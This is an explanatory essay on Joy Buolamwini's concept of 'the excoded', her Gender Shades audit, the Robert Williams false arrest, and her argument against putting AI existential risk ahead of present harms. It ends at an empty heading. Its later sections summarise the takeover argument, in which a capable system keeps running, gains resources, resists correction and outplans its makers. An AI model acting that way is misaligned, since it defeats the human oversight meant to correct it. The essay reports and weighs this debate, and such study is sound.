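# Joy Buolamwini's "the excoded" and the argument over existential risk from AI

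## Who the excoded are and where the word comes from

"The excoded" is the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini's word for people whom artificial intelligence (AI) systems harm or put at risk of harm. It blends "excluded" and "code". The excoded include a man arrested because face recognition software confused him with a thief, and a tenant rejected by a screening algorithm. Buolamwini brought the word to a wide public in 2023, when she used it to answer prominent AI researchers and company heads who were warning that AI might one day wipe out humanity. The dispute that followed is about how to weigh the harm AI already does against a catastrophe it might cause later.

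### The white mask and the coded gaze

The word comes from a student project that Buolamwini (2023) describes in her memoir, *Unmasking AI*. In 2015, as a new graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, she built a mirror that laid another face, such as the tennis player Serena Williams's, over the user's reflection. To make the image follow her movements, she added a webcam and a free face-tracking library that other programmers had written. The software could not find her face, but it found one she had drawn on her palm. It also found a white Halloween mask when she put it on, and the detection box vanished when she took the mask off.

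She had run into the problem before. As an undergraduate, she had used her roommate's fair-skinned face to finish a robot that played peekaboo. In Hong Kong in 2011, a start-up's robot running the same software had struggled to detect her.

Buolamwini called what she had run into the "coded gaze", after the "male gaze" that media scholars find in film and art. In a 2018 essay for the New York Times, she traced it to the priorities and prejudices, conscious or not, of the people who design AI systems. In the book, she widened the definition to cover anyone with the power to shape technology, which would include the executive who sets the testing budget as well as the engineer. A team that tests its software only on faces like its own can build in the coded gaze without intending any harm.

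In 2016 Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which combines research, art and campaigning against harmful AI. She announced it in a TEDx talk (transcript hosted by Amara), where she asked the audience to join an "incoding movement" of more inclusive data and public reporting of bias. She did not yet have a name for the people the League was meant to defend; Strickland notes in *Why AI should move slow and fix things* that "the excoded" came later.

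### Gender Shades

A single failure in a free software library proves little about the industry. Gender Shades, which began as Buolamwini's master's thesis and became a 2018 paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, attempted to measure the problem in commercial products.

Developers tested their systems on standard collections of photographs that were demographically unbalanced. Buolamwini (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, her written testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, gave the example of Labeled Faces in the Wild, the leading benchmark of its day. Facebook's researchers had reported 97.35 percent accuracy on it in 2014. Its faces were 77.5 percent male and 83.5 percent white, so a system could score well overall while doing badly on women and people who weren't white.

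Buolamwini therefore built her own benchmark from photographs of members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. It held 1,270 faces, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *press* page. She labelled each face as male or female and gave it one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which comes from dermatology. She grouped types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. She chose skin type over race because racial categories are social, and people within one category can look very different. She then ran every face through commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

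All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's misclassified 20.8 percent of them and made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. The error rates for the same two groups were 34.5 and 0.8 percent for Face++, and 34.7 and 0.3 percent for IBM. Buolamwini's testimony gives the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men as .08 percent, and some summaries repeat it, but the accuracy figures in her book imply 0.8 percent. Among women with the darkest skin type, error rates reached 46.8 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

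Separate averages for sex and skin would have hidden much of this. IBM's product was 87.9 percent accurate overall, with a gap of 14.7 points between men and women but 34.4 points between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women. Face++ was most accurate on darker-skinned men, at 99.3 percent, so it failed on the combination of dark skin and female sex rather than on dark skin alone. Buolamwini therefore insists on "intersectional" testing, which examines such combinations directly.

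Hal Abelson, a member of Buolamwini's thesis committee, asked what harm there was in a computer misjudging the gender of a member of parliament. Buolamwini thought the insult was harm enough. She also replied that developers were using the same machine-learning techniques to pick out criminal suspects and detect skin cancer. The shared techniques are a sound reason to test those systems, but they don't show how accurate the systems are, because guessing a stranger's gender and matching a face to a name are different tasks.

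IBM responded to the audit by repeating the study internally, where it found similar results, and building a new model. By its own count, the new model was 96.5 percent accurate on darker-skinned women, up from 65.3 percent. In the League's later test, IBM scored 88.5 percent. Buolamwini says the results differ because IBM set a confidence threshold of 0.99, while her team accepted every label the software gave.

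### From "excluded" to "excoded"

In her memoir, Buolamwini traces the idea to a dinner in New York in February 2018, during the conference where she presented Gender Shades. A corporate sponsor hosted the dinner, and the guests were discussing how to use AI for good. She writes that she thought of the many people who would never be invited to such a table, and of "the excoded". A memoir written five years later is weak evidence for when the word originated, but the word was in print by June 2019, when her testimony to Congress included a section headed "The ExCoded: Further Marginalizing the Already Marginalized".

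She gave no definition there, so readers have to infer one from the examples under the heading. They include visa applicants who must hand over their social media accounts, poor families whom a child-welfare program in Pennsylvania flags too readily, and dark-skinned patients missing from the data used to build a skin cancer detector. Nearly all of them belong to groups that were disadvantaged before any software was used on them.

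By 2023 the word had a broader meaning. The introduction to *Unmasking AI* describes people as "excluded—indeed, excoded" from systems whose designers did not have them in mind, which fits the case of the white mask. The twelfth chapter also counts as excoded the "people being harmed now" by AI systems and anyone such systems might harm later. Its examples are a hospital algorithm that denies someone care or an organ transplant, a refused loan, software that rejects a résumé, and a tenant-screening program that denies someone housing. Some of these people are excluded from a system, while others are harmed because a system assesses them wrongly.

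That November she broadened the term again. In *‘Unmasking AI’ and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, an interview with Nabiha Syed for the news site The Markup, she said the excoded included people in "endangered professions" and the actor Tom Hanks, whose AI-generated double had advertised a service he never endorsed. "We can all be excoded," she said. When IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked her about superintelligent AI, she answered that the existential risk she worried about was being excoded, a reversal her larger argument depends on.

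On its page *Welcome to the ajl community*, the League asks visitors to "share your excoded experience" and offers to connect people harmed by AI with help. Its harm-reporting page, *Share Your Story. Spark Change*, does not use the word, but covers eight areas, including deepfakes, education, housing and transportation.

The term is this broad for a good political reason. Without a shared name, a refused tenant, a misidentified suspect and an illustrator whose work trained an image generator might never see themselves as having a common cause. A broad term also helps comfortable readers see that the problem could reach them. In her doctoral thesis, *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits*, Buolamwini (2022) argues that error rates alone do not show the harm to people. Having a name for those people helps to show it.

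Nobody can say how many excoded people there are. If being at risk is enough, nearly everyone is excoded. If only actual harm counts, as in the definition Buolamwini gave in CogX's *Unmasking the coded gaze*, a researcher still has to decide when the software caused the harm and when it merely passed along someone else's decision. Many victims will never know software harmed them, such as job applicants who are rejected without an explanation. In Masters of Scale's podcast episode *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone*, Buolamwini says of the known false arrests that "these are the stories we know about". A reporting website helps to find more cases, but it counts only people who file reports.

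The term is so broad that it also mixes problems with different remedies. Better testing might have helped a woman whose face was misread by software, but it would not help a translator who loses work because software translates well.

Buolamwini writes that no one is immune, but that "those already marginalized are at greater risk". Gender Shades supports this for one kind of product, and it likely also holds wherever a system learns from records of past discrimination or its victims cannot afford a lawyer. The claim is less obvious for cloned voices and faces, since fame can attract that abuse, so it needs to be checked separately for each kind of harm.

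### Robert Williams

Buolamwini most often names Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area, as excoded. In 2018 a thief took several watches from a shop in Detroit. Michigan's state police ran a still from the security video through face recognition software, which returned Williams's driving licence photograph as a possible match. Detroit detectives put his picture in a photo line-up, and a security contractor who had seen only the video picked him out. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters.

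Williams spent about thirty hours in custody. When the police showed him the image of the man he supposedly resembled, he told them that it looked nothing like him and asked whether they thought all Black people looked alike. Prosecutors dropped the case. His arrest was the first known of its kind in the United States, and others have followed.

Williams sued, with the American Civil Liberties Union among his lawyers. In June 2024 Detroit settled for $300,000 and agreed to bar its police from arresting anyone based only on a face recognition result, or on a line-up based only on such a result. The city also agreed to review cases dating back to 2017 in which officers had used the technology to help obtain an arrest warrant. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on whether the software was biased.

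The League had given Williams its first Gender Shades Justice Award "for being excoded". On 20 June 2023, at a White House roundtable on AI in San Francisco, Buolamwini had someone pass President Biden a photograph of Williams and his daughters with the award. Biden asked whether police had arrested Williams because he was African American. She said yes, and pointed to government tests in which some algorithms failed far more often on Black and Asian faces. When Biden asked what he should do, she urged him to stop airport security from using face recognition on domestic flights and to end its use for mass surveillance.

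Her "yes" was more certain than the evidence allows. Higher error rates make a false match more likely for a Black man, but they are not enough to establish why this one happened. Human mistakes also led to Williams's arrest. Detectives treated a lead as proof, and a line-up that should have checked the software's match only repeated it. The case still strongly supports Buolamwini's argument, because she also warns about institutions trusting machines too much. It also shows that more accurate software would have solved only part of the problem.

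### Existential risk and the statements of 2023

Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. With AI, the fear is that systems far more capable than people will pursue goals their makers did not intend and can no longer correct. In a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine given the task of making paper clips uses more and more of the world's resources to make them.

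People often tie this fear to longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Trillions of people might live in that future, so on this view even a small reduction in the chance of extinction matters a great deal. But people who aren't longtermists can also fear extinction, because it would kill everyone now alive.

Two research communities had grown up around these different worries. AI ethics deals mainly with bias, accountability and power in systems already in use, and the conference where Buolamwini presented Gender Shades is one of its main venues. AI safety deals mainly with keeping advanced AI under control and preventing catastrophe.

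The safety community's concerns reached the front pages in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of control over civilisation, but the big laboratories did not pause.

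The one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety released on 30 May, ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but proposed no specific measures. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, so the people warning of extinction now included those building the most advanced systems.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, signed both. Four years earlier, he had signed an open letter defending Buolamwini and her colleague Deborah Raji after Amazon attacked their finding that its face analysis software was biased.

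## Buolamwini's case against putting existential risk first

Buolamwini makes her case in "Deserted Desserts", the twelfth chapter of *Unmasking AI*, which came out five months after the Statement on AI Risk. The chapter's title refers to the sponsor's dinner in 2018 where, by her account, she thought of the excoded. The host told his guests, "We hold power," and she replied that the others did not have power like his. When another guest asked everyone to think about the people in Africa, Gebru answered that she was an Ethiopian refugee and that local people should lead such work. Margaret Mitchell, another AI researcher, then questioned the sponsor's plans for health data. The host left before dessert, and other guests soon followed.

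The quarrel made Buolamwini think about her own attempts to do good. As an undergraduate, she had written a tablet app at her childhood home in Tennessee for surveys of trachoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and had flown to Ethiopia to test it. The internet there was too slow to upload the data, and the tablets had no keyboard for Amharic, which the health workers needed. She concluded that people far from a problem are bad at deciding what matters about it. In the rest of the chapter, she makes much the same complaint about people who put the risk of extinction first.

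### The argument in six steps

The chapter mixes memoir with argument. Taken out of the story, the argument runs like this:

1. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available, ranks causes by scale and leaves out injustice.
2. Longtermism extends the ranking to people who do not exist yet and puts them ahead of people alive now. Its fear of machine rule may partly be the fear of powerful people that they will lose their place.
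3. Existing AI systems are more dangerous than hypothetical ones "because they are real".
4. Calling the hypothetical harm more important shifts money and lawmakers' attention away from the existing harm.
5. Companies that fear their tools could end humanity could decline to release them.
6. Denying people care, housing or work is a form of violence, so AI "can kill us slowly" without any superintelligence.

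Buolamwini met effective altruism at Oxford, where she was a Rhodes scholar, and found its reasoning "at first enticing". One of its suggestions was to take a well-paid job in banking and give the money away. She objects to comparing charities by the number of people each one helps, because that number leaves out who caused the need and who profits from it. A donor may pay for bed nets and never question the arrangements that left people unable to buy their own. A handful of wrongful arrests would count for very little in such a ranking, even though the police wronged every one of those people.

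She doesn't deny that future people matter. She places longtermists in an old tradition of concern for descendants, and says that protecting those descendants means dealing with "present and addressable dangers". A police department, for example, can stop making arrests based on a face match this week, but nobody can test a remedy on a machine that doesn't exist. She also hopes that fixing today's systems will lead to a future in which AI's burdens fall less heavily on marginalized people, so she sees the present work as serving the long term too.

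Her remark about motives is weaker, because she gives no evidence for it. She asks whether the threat is really that more people will be harmed, or whether those who now hold power fear being marginalized themselves. She writes that machine overlords would replace human ones whose decisions already hurt billions of people.

Buolamwini's case rests mostly on the claim that existing systems are more dangerous because they are real. Her examples are software that marks an innocent person as a suspect, robots in policing, and self-driving cars that lose track of pedestrians. All of these can endanger lives without advanced intelligence. As a literal comparison, the claim is incomplete. Danger depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and the fact that a system is real settles only the likelihood. Buolamwini evidently thinks extinction is unlikely, since she calls it a "hyperbolic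 jump" to say that we are on a path to sentient systems that will destroy humankind. She doesn't argue for this view or estimate the probability.

The claim is stronger if it is about whom to help first. A man who has spent a night in a cell because of a software error is owed something in a way that a person who might suffer from a future machine is not. Buolamwini's complaint that effective altruists overlook injustice suggests that she at least partly means this.

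Buolamwini words the distraction argument more narrowly than many people who repeat it. She objects to "minimizing existing AI harms" by calling hypothetical ones more important, so her criticism does not apply to someone who worries about both and plays down neither. Her example is Anthropic, which emerged in 2021 as an AI safety company and received more than $700 million in under eighteen months. She asks what similar resources might do for harms that are "neither hypothetical nor distant". The sum is a rough measure of safety spending, because Anthropic also builds and sells AI models. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes a broader version of the argument. She argues that presenting the public with a choice between an AI apocalypse and an AI redemption means asking people to ignore data centers and AI weapons while executives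 grow rich.

The suggestion that frightened companies could hold back their products is partly a test of whether their fear is sincere. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* makes the same point in its title. Buolamwini also thinks stopping is practical. When IEEE Spectrum asked whether she wanted to reverse course on popular generative AI tools, she pointed to Facebook, which deleted a billion faceprints around the time of a $650 million settlement over its use of people's face data. In a 2025 interview with the podcast Design Matters, she said that every American company her team had audited had stopped selling face recognition to the police.

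These cases show that a company can withdraw a technology that works. But Facebook was under legal pressure, and the other companies had faced public criticism. Neither case shows that a company will give up its main product because its leaders are afraid of it.

### Structural violence

The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung coined the term "structural violence" for the harm that institutions do when they keep people from meeting their basic needs. In his 1969 essay, harm counts as violence if someone could have avoided it. He would not call a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century violence, because no one could cure the disease, but he would call a death from it today violence, because the medicine exists and the patient did not get it. This is true even if nobody attacked the patient or wanted them to die.

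Buolamwini applies the idea to AI systems that control access to what people need. Forbes Italia's *IA, tutti temono la fine dell'umanità* (2026) recounts a well-known health care case, in which a study in the journal Science examined an algorithm that chose patients for extra care and used past spending as its measure of need. Less money had gone to Black patients, so the algorithm rated them healthier than white patients who were just as sick and gave the white patients priority. This result required no hostile intent from the programmers and very little intelligence in the software.

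Galtung's test also limits what counts as violence in a way her chapter does not discuss. There are fewer donor organs than patients who need them, so some patients will go without however the organs are allocated. An algorithm's rejection of a patient counts as violence in Galtung's sense only if a fairer or more accurate method would have saved people who died.

How literally to take "kill us slowly" depends on the example. In the IEEE Spectrum interview, Buolamwini spoke of people dying slowly through lack of adequate health care, housing and economic opportunity, which can shorten lives. The notes for *The Hidden Biases Built Into Every AI System* (2026), an episode of the podcast I've Got Questions with Sinead Bovell, describe the phrase more mildly, as long-term harm that limits opportunities and reinforces inequality. Losing an opportunity is a real harm but usually not a fatal one,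 so the phrase fits the hospital example much better than the bank example.

### Adding to x-risk or replacing it

In the book, Buolamwini first uses "x-risk" in its usual sense, the hypothetical existential risk from AI. A few paragraphs later, she writes that x-risk also makes her think of "the risk and reality of being excoded." Her examples are denials of care, credit, work and housing, all of which she says are real. Forbes Italia describes a housing case in which the screening company SafeRent Solutions paid $2.3 million to settle a lawsuit by more than 400 plaintiffs, who said its algorithm gave disproportionately low scores to Black and Hispanic applicants who used housing vouchers.

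*We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (Buolamwini, 2023), an excerpt that MIT Technology Review ran the day before the book came out, drops the word "also". In it, Buolamwini says that when she thinks of x-risk, she thinks of the people AI harms or may harm, and of being excoded. The word "also" had made being excoded a worry alongside extinction, and without it a reader could easily conclude that being excoded is what x-risk really means.

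The most likely explanation is editing. In the book, Buolamwini defines the excoded just before the sentence about x-risk, as she looks across the dinner table. The magazine cut most of the dinner and moved the definition into the x-risk passage. It also started the excerpt after her discussion of effective altruism, longtermism and Anthropic's funding, so its readers saw the new use of "x-risk" without the criticism that leads up to it.

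When she told IEEE Spectrum that the x-risk she worried about was being excoded, she stayed closer to the magazine's wording. The title of an October 2023 episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, *Why AI Bias Is Existential with Dr. Joy Buolamwini*, goes further and calls bias itself existential. The episode's summary makes a weaker claim, listing bias, discrimination and the concentration of power in technology companies as the most urgent risks.

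So in the book she adds to the concept of existential risk, and in the interview she comes close to replacing it, though there she is describing her own concerns, not proposing a definition. Either way, the new sense differs from the old in who faces the risk and how much they could lose. Existential risk threatens humanity as a whole, while being excoded happens to one person at a time, who may lose anything from a loan to their life. By redefining the term, she claims the urgency of the word "existential" for the harms she describes. The redefinition doesn't show how likely extinction is, so on that question her argument has to rely on the claim that the danger is hypothetical.

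### Autonomous weapons

Buolamwini is "not opposed to preventing the creation of fatal AI systems". She wants governments to adopt the protections sought by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013 and seeks an international law against automated killing. She told IEEE Spectrum that she was concerned about giving AI systems the power to make "kill decisions".

Her reasons don't involve superintelligence. Her research on face analysis showed that software can misread a person with high confidence, and a weapon that does so may kill the wrong one. The campaign also opposes "digital dehumanization", its term for reducing people to data and then using the data in ways that harm them. That description would cover a tenant-screening program as well as an armed drone, which is probably part of why the campaign appeals to her.

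In preferring the real to the hypothetical, Buolamwini objects to giving priority to a danger that depends, as she sees it, on an unproven leap from today's software to machines that destroy humankind. She can't mean that governments should wait for victims, because she supports a ban on autonomous weapons, which is meant to prevent future deaths, and her definition of the excoded includes people who are only at risk.

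### Her statements since the book

Since 2023 Buolamwini has said more about surveillance, labor and redress than about extinction. By 2025 much of her attention was on airports. She told Design Matters that American airport security planned to extend face recognition to 400 airports, and that few travelers knew they had a right to refuse the scan. The League surveyed travelers and found that they often missed the signs. She took the results to the Department of Homeland Security, which she said had promised to put the opt-out on the kiosk.

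In the same interview she warned against a proposal in Congress to suspend state regulation of AI for ten years. "That's what we should be putting our eyes on right now," she said. The proposal threatened to remove legal protections against harms that people already suffer, and her distraction argument is about losing protections like these. But she did not blame the proposal on fear of extinction.

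She also made clear that better accuracy would not satisfy her. A face recognition system that never made a mistake could still excode people if it were combined with cameras everywhere, because it could follow them to a protest or a place of worship. The false arrests and wrong diagnoses in the book came from "subpar intelligence", but this harm would not, so her case does not depend on AI remaining unreliable.

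In the University of Oxford podcast *Connecting global conversations on ethical AI* (2026), recorded in Nairobi, Buolamwini described the excoded as people "condemned, convicted, exploited, otherwise harmed by AI systems". She called systems whose makers exploit people to build them "blood AI", by analogy with blood diamonds, and gave the example of Kenyan content moderators who screen traumatic material for poor pay. The word "exploited" therefore includes people whom AI companies harm while building their systems, even though an algorithm may never decide whether those people get a loan or a job.

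Buolamwini asked for redress as well as apology. She said companies run a pilot and then leave without fixing the problems it caused. Collecting the evidence is also hard on the people who do it. The Algorithmic Justice League's analysts, who read reports of harm all day, have tended to stay about a year.

Forbes Italia also reports her as saying that a focus on existential threats is inherently elitist and draws attention away from harm to poorer communities, but it gives no date or occasion for the remark. The remark adds little to the chapter, where she complains that elite institutions teach Bostrom's paper clip example to students they are preparing for power.

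### Her place in the AI ethics camp

Buolamwini's closest allies answered the existential warnings before her book appeared. Gebru and Mitchell, with the linguist Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, wrote the 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", an early criticism of the race to build larger language models. In March 2023, days after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, the four published a reply. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought hype and fearmongering overshadowed these proposals. They argued that the harms of AI come from the acts of people and companies, and that the letter left out exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power. They called for laws on transparency, accountability and labor, and for the people most affected to have a say.

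Buolamwini shares nearly all of this, including the wish to hear from affected people, which is close to the point of her dinner story. But Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna went further that August in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, where they called AI's potential to wipe out humanity "imagined". Buolamwini usually calls the danger "hypothetical", which leaves open the possibility that it will turn out to be real.

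Buolamwini's argument differs more from that of "The TESCREAL Bundle", which Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published in 2024. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' shared ideals to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that those ideals drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, among both those who promise utopia and those who warn of doom. They want engineers to build systems with a defined purpose, which others can test for safety. Buolamwini's chapter criticizes only the last two movements. She faults them for neglecting injustice and protecting the status quo, not for any link to eugenics.

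Gebru also makes a stronger charge about motive. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. She says company heads market unreliable products as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. To prove this, Gebru would need evidence of what the companies ask lawmakers for. Buolamwini's distraction argument needs less evidence, because executives could sincerely fear extinction and still draw money and attention away from the excoded.

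## The replies to her argument

Few people have answered Buolamwini by name on existential risk, and those who have seldom mention the excoded. Most of the serious objections are to the wider claim that focusing on existential risk distracts from present harms. Some of these objections apply to her chapter with little change, but others don't apply because she claims less than many of her allies do.

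### On stage, on air and in review

On 7 November 2023 Buolamwini appeared in San Francisco with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had signed the Statement on AI Risk that May. The Commonwealth Club's *Joy Buolamwini and Sam Altman* (2023) lists the Wall Street Journal reporter Deepa Seetharaman as the moderator. According to The Stanford Daily's *OpenAI CEO, Algorithmic Justice League founder call for responsible and equitable AI* (2023), the main subjects were elections, regulation and unequal access to AI, though the event was an obvious occasion to argue about extinction.

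Altman worried that new models could persuade voters one at a time, and Buolamwini worried about deepfakes. Altman thought companies like his were responsible for making sure that marginalized communities have a say, while Buolamwini wanted governments to step in. She said companies would be more cautious if they faced consequences for mistakes such as a bad translation that labels a religious person a terrorist. Altman said OpenAI had called for regulation before any other company. Emily Tianshi, a student in the audience, thought he talked "as if he didn't have direct control over those harms". Her remark resembles Buolamwini's complaint about companies that fear what they are building. The newspaper reported no exchange about extinction, though there may have been one.

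Buolamwini had addressed the dispute more directly two weeks earlier on *Your Undivided Attention*. In the episode, *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* (Center for Humane Technology, 2023), she challenged the assumptions of technology leaders who promote "alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Aza Raskin, one of the hosts, said Altman expected superintelligence in four years, which the Center later corrected to ten. Either timeline, if right, would make the danger harder to dismiss as distant.

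Angela Nguyen, a Stanford undergraduate, reviewed *Unmasking AI* for the university's GRACE journal. She shares Buolamwini's impatience with companies that race toward superintelligence while their current products fail marginalized groups, and asks why anyone would build on bad foundations and fix them later. But she has spent time among people in both AI safety and technology ethics, and thinks the two groups can work together on what she calls "sociotechnical safety", which would start with safe design and continue through every stage of development. She gives the idea only a sentence or two, doesn't say who should get the money when the two groups want different things, and never uses the word "excoded".

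### One percent of eight billion

The simplest objection to Buolamwini is that a hypothetical danger can deserve more attention than a real one if its expected harm is greater. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. That amounts to 80 million expected deaths, a greater harm than any plausible number of wrongful arrests. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) describes a much larger scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles to accuse families of fraud and pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty, but by this calculation the expected deaths outweigh that harm too.

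Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI. Rolling Stone asked him that year about the risks Gebru had raised in the paper that led to her losing her job at Google. He answered that machines replacing people as the "apex intelligence" were "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". When Democracy Now! asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes both men as examples of what is wrong with AI safety.

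Buolamwini could reply that nobody has measured the 1 percent. If the chance were one in a million, the same calculation would give 8,000 expected deaths instead of 80 million, so the answer depends almost entirely on a guess. The 80 million figure also isn't the number of lives a safety project would save. A project that cut the chance from 1 percent to 0.99 percent would save 800,000 expected lives, which is still a great many, but its donors couldn't check that it had done so. A hospital, by contrast, can check whether a corrected algorithm refers more of its sick Black patients for extra care. These objections are a good reason to distrust precise calculations about extinction, but not to treat its probability as zero.

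She could also object that the sum ignores who bears the harm. Silva develops this objection from the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought mistakes the well-being of a wealthy white elite for that of humanity. On this view, whoever defines "catastrophe" decides whose suffering counts as one. Silva sees this in the safety frameworks of leading AI developers, which describe the dangers that would make a company add safeguards or hold back a model. The frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for racial discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover discriminatory harm.

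Silva also used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their titles and abstracts. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, eight mentioned race. This low count is partly built into the method, which put each paper in only one category and defined research on discrimination as ethics. The frameworks are better evidence, because companies chose those thresholds themselves.

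Extinction would kill the excoded along with everyone else, so unequal burdens today do not make it less bad. The objection about who bears the harm is strongest against people who use the sum to delay remedies for present harms. Detroit's new rules on face recognition, one such remedy, took no resources from research on controlling AI.

### Capable rather than sentient

Buolamwini's doubts are about "sentient" systems, but the usual argument for existential risk doesn't involve sentience, the capacity to feel. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set it out as follows in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so they may give a system the wrong goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, gains resources and keeps its goal unchanged, so a capable system is likely to pursue these too. Bostrom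 calls this "instrumental convergence". If the system could also improve itself, it might quickly become far more capable than people. By the time its makers saw that it was doing the wrong thing, it could resist correction and outplan them.

An AI would not need feelings to do any of this, just as a chess program does not need them to beat its user. Swoboda and colleagues also describe a route to extinction in which people with bad intentions use AI to help make weapons. In 2022 researchers showed that a system for designing medicines could instead generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

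Most of Buolamwini's complaint would stand without the word "sentient". The software that misidentified Williams didn't improve itself or resist anyone, and a machine takeover requires several further things to be true. But one of her own examples supports the first step of the argument for existential risk. Brauner and Chan cite the hospital algorithm, which used past spending to measure need, as a case of designers failing to get what they intended. This is the Midas problem in a system with very little intelligence. People still dispute whether the same kind of failure could become uncontrollable in a far more capable system.

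### A warning before the arrests

Buolamwini presented the Gender Shades audit in February 2018, nearly two years before Detroit police arrested Williams in the first such case to become known. In her interview with Syed, she named Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid as three more people whom police had falsely arrested. When she published the audit, she had no such cases to cite and inferred from errors in gender classification that related software could do serious harm.

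So Buolamwini can't object to acting on foreseen harm, and people who fear extinction can point to her record as a reason to heed warnings. Her best answer is that she had error rates for products companies were already selling, and the companies could check them. A forecast of machine takeover has to extrapolate much further from anything researchers can measure today.

Brauner and Chan propose narrowing that gap with more audits. They note that auditing exposed bias in face recognition and argue that it could also catch systems that undermine human control. Buolamwini would probably welcome this, since it applies her own method to a danger she considers remote.

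Detroit could learn from its mistake with Williams, but Swoboda and colleagues argue that humanity would probably get only one chance to deal with a hostile superintelligence. They add that AI models sometimes develop abilities that their developers didn't predict, which makes it hard to know when to stop. If they are right, the kind of proof that Gender Shades provided could come too late.

### One word for two questions

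Swoboda and colleagues criticize Buolamwini for moving from lethal weapons to individual deaths to structural violence in her discussion of existential risk without clearly separating them. They don't discuss the term "excoded", but her reuse of "x-risk" for the risk of being excoded is the clearest example of the problem they describe.

The criticism is fair, because whom to help first is a separate question from how likely humanity is to die out. Buolamwini might reply that a patient who dies after an algorithm denies him care did face an existential risk. But a government deciding whether to restrict the training of a new model still needs to know whether the model could endanger everyone.

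Swoboda and colleagues find that Bengio, too, uses "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably. They limit existential risk to extinction and don't use the philosopher Toby Ord's broader definition, which also includes permanent collapse and a dystopia from which humanity can't recover. The broader definition suits Buolamwini's argument better. Under it, constant surveillance with flawless face recognition might qualify as an existential risk if no one could ever undo it, but a wrongly refused loan would not.

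### Does fear of extinction distract?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from a Nature editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and remarks by critics such as Gebru. In their version, talk of existential risk attracts investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they lobby for self-regulation, and leads companies and politicians to focus on future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes anything away from efforts to address present harms.

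They find little support for any of it. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, so present failures can still embarrass a company into acting. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk. They concede that the two concerns sometimes compete. A developer worried about bias might spend money cleaning its training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction.

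These examples show that present harms have stayed on the agenda, but not how much more lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Co-author Risto Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he is not neutral.

Buolamwini's narrower complaint, that some people play down present harms, holds up better against this objection. Tegmark does play them down in his remark, and Hinton comes close in his. She still needs evidence that such remarks shift money or legislation, but she doesn't have to show that every discussion of extinction does so.

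Bengio is an obvious counterexample to the idea that people must choose between addressing AI's present harms and its existential risk, since he defended Buolamwini's research and later signed both of the 2023 statements. Brauner and Chan, who helped to draft the extinction statement, argue for addressing both. They compare AI to climate change, where governments have to deal with air pollution and present disasters while preventing worse ones. They trace both kinds of AI harm to the same causes: developers can't make systems behave reliably as intended, and competition rewards them for releasing systems anyway. Their remedies include public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social effects.

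Buolamwini could accept everything on that list, but the shared causes don't cover all of her cases. Accurate face recognition used for mass surveillance works as its operators intend, so only a limit on its use would protect the people being watched.

### Sincerity and competition

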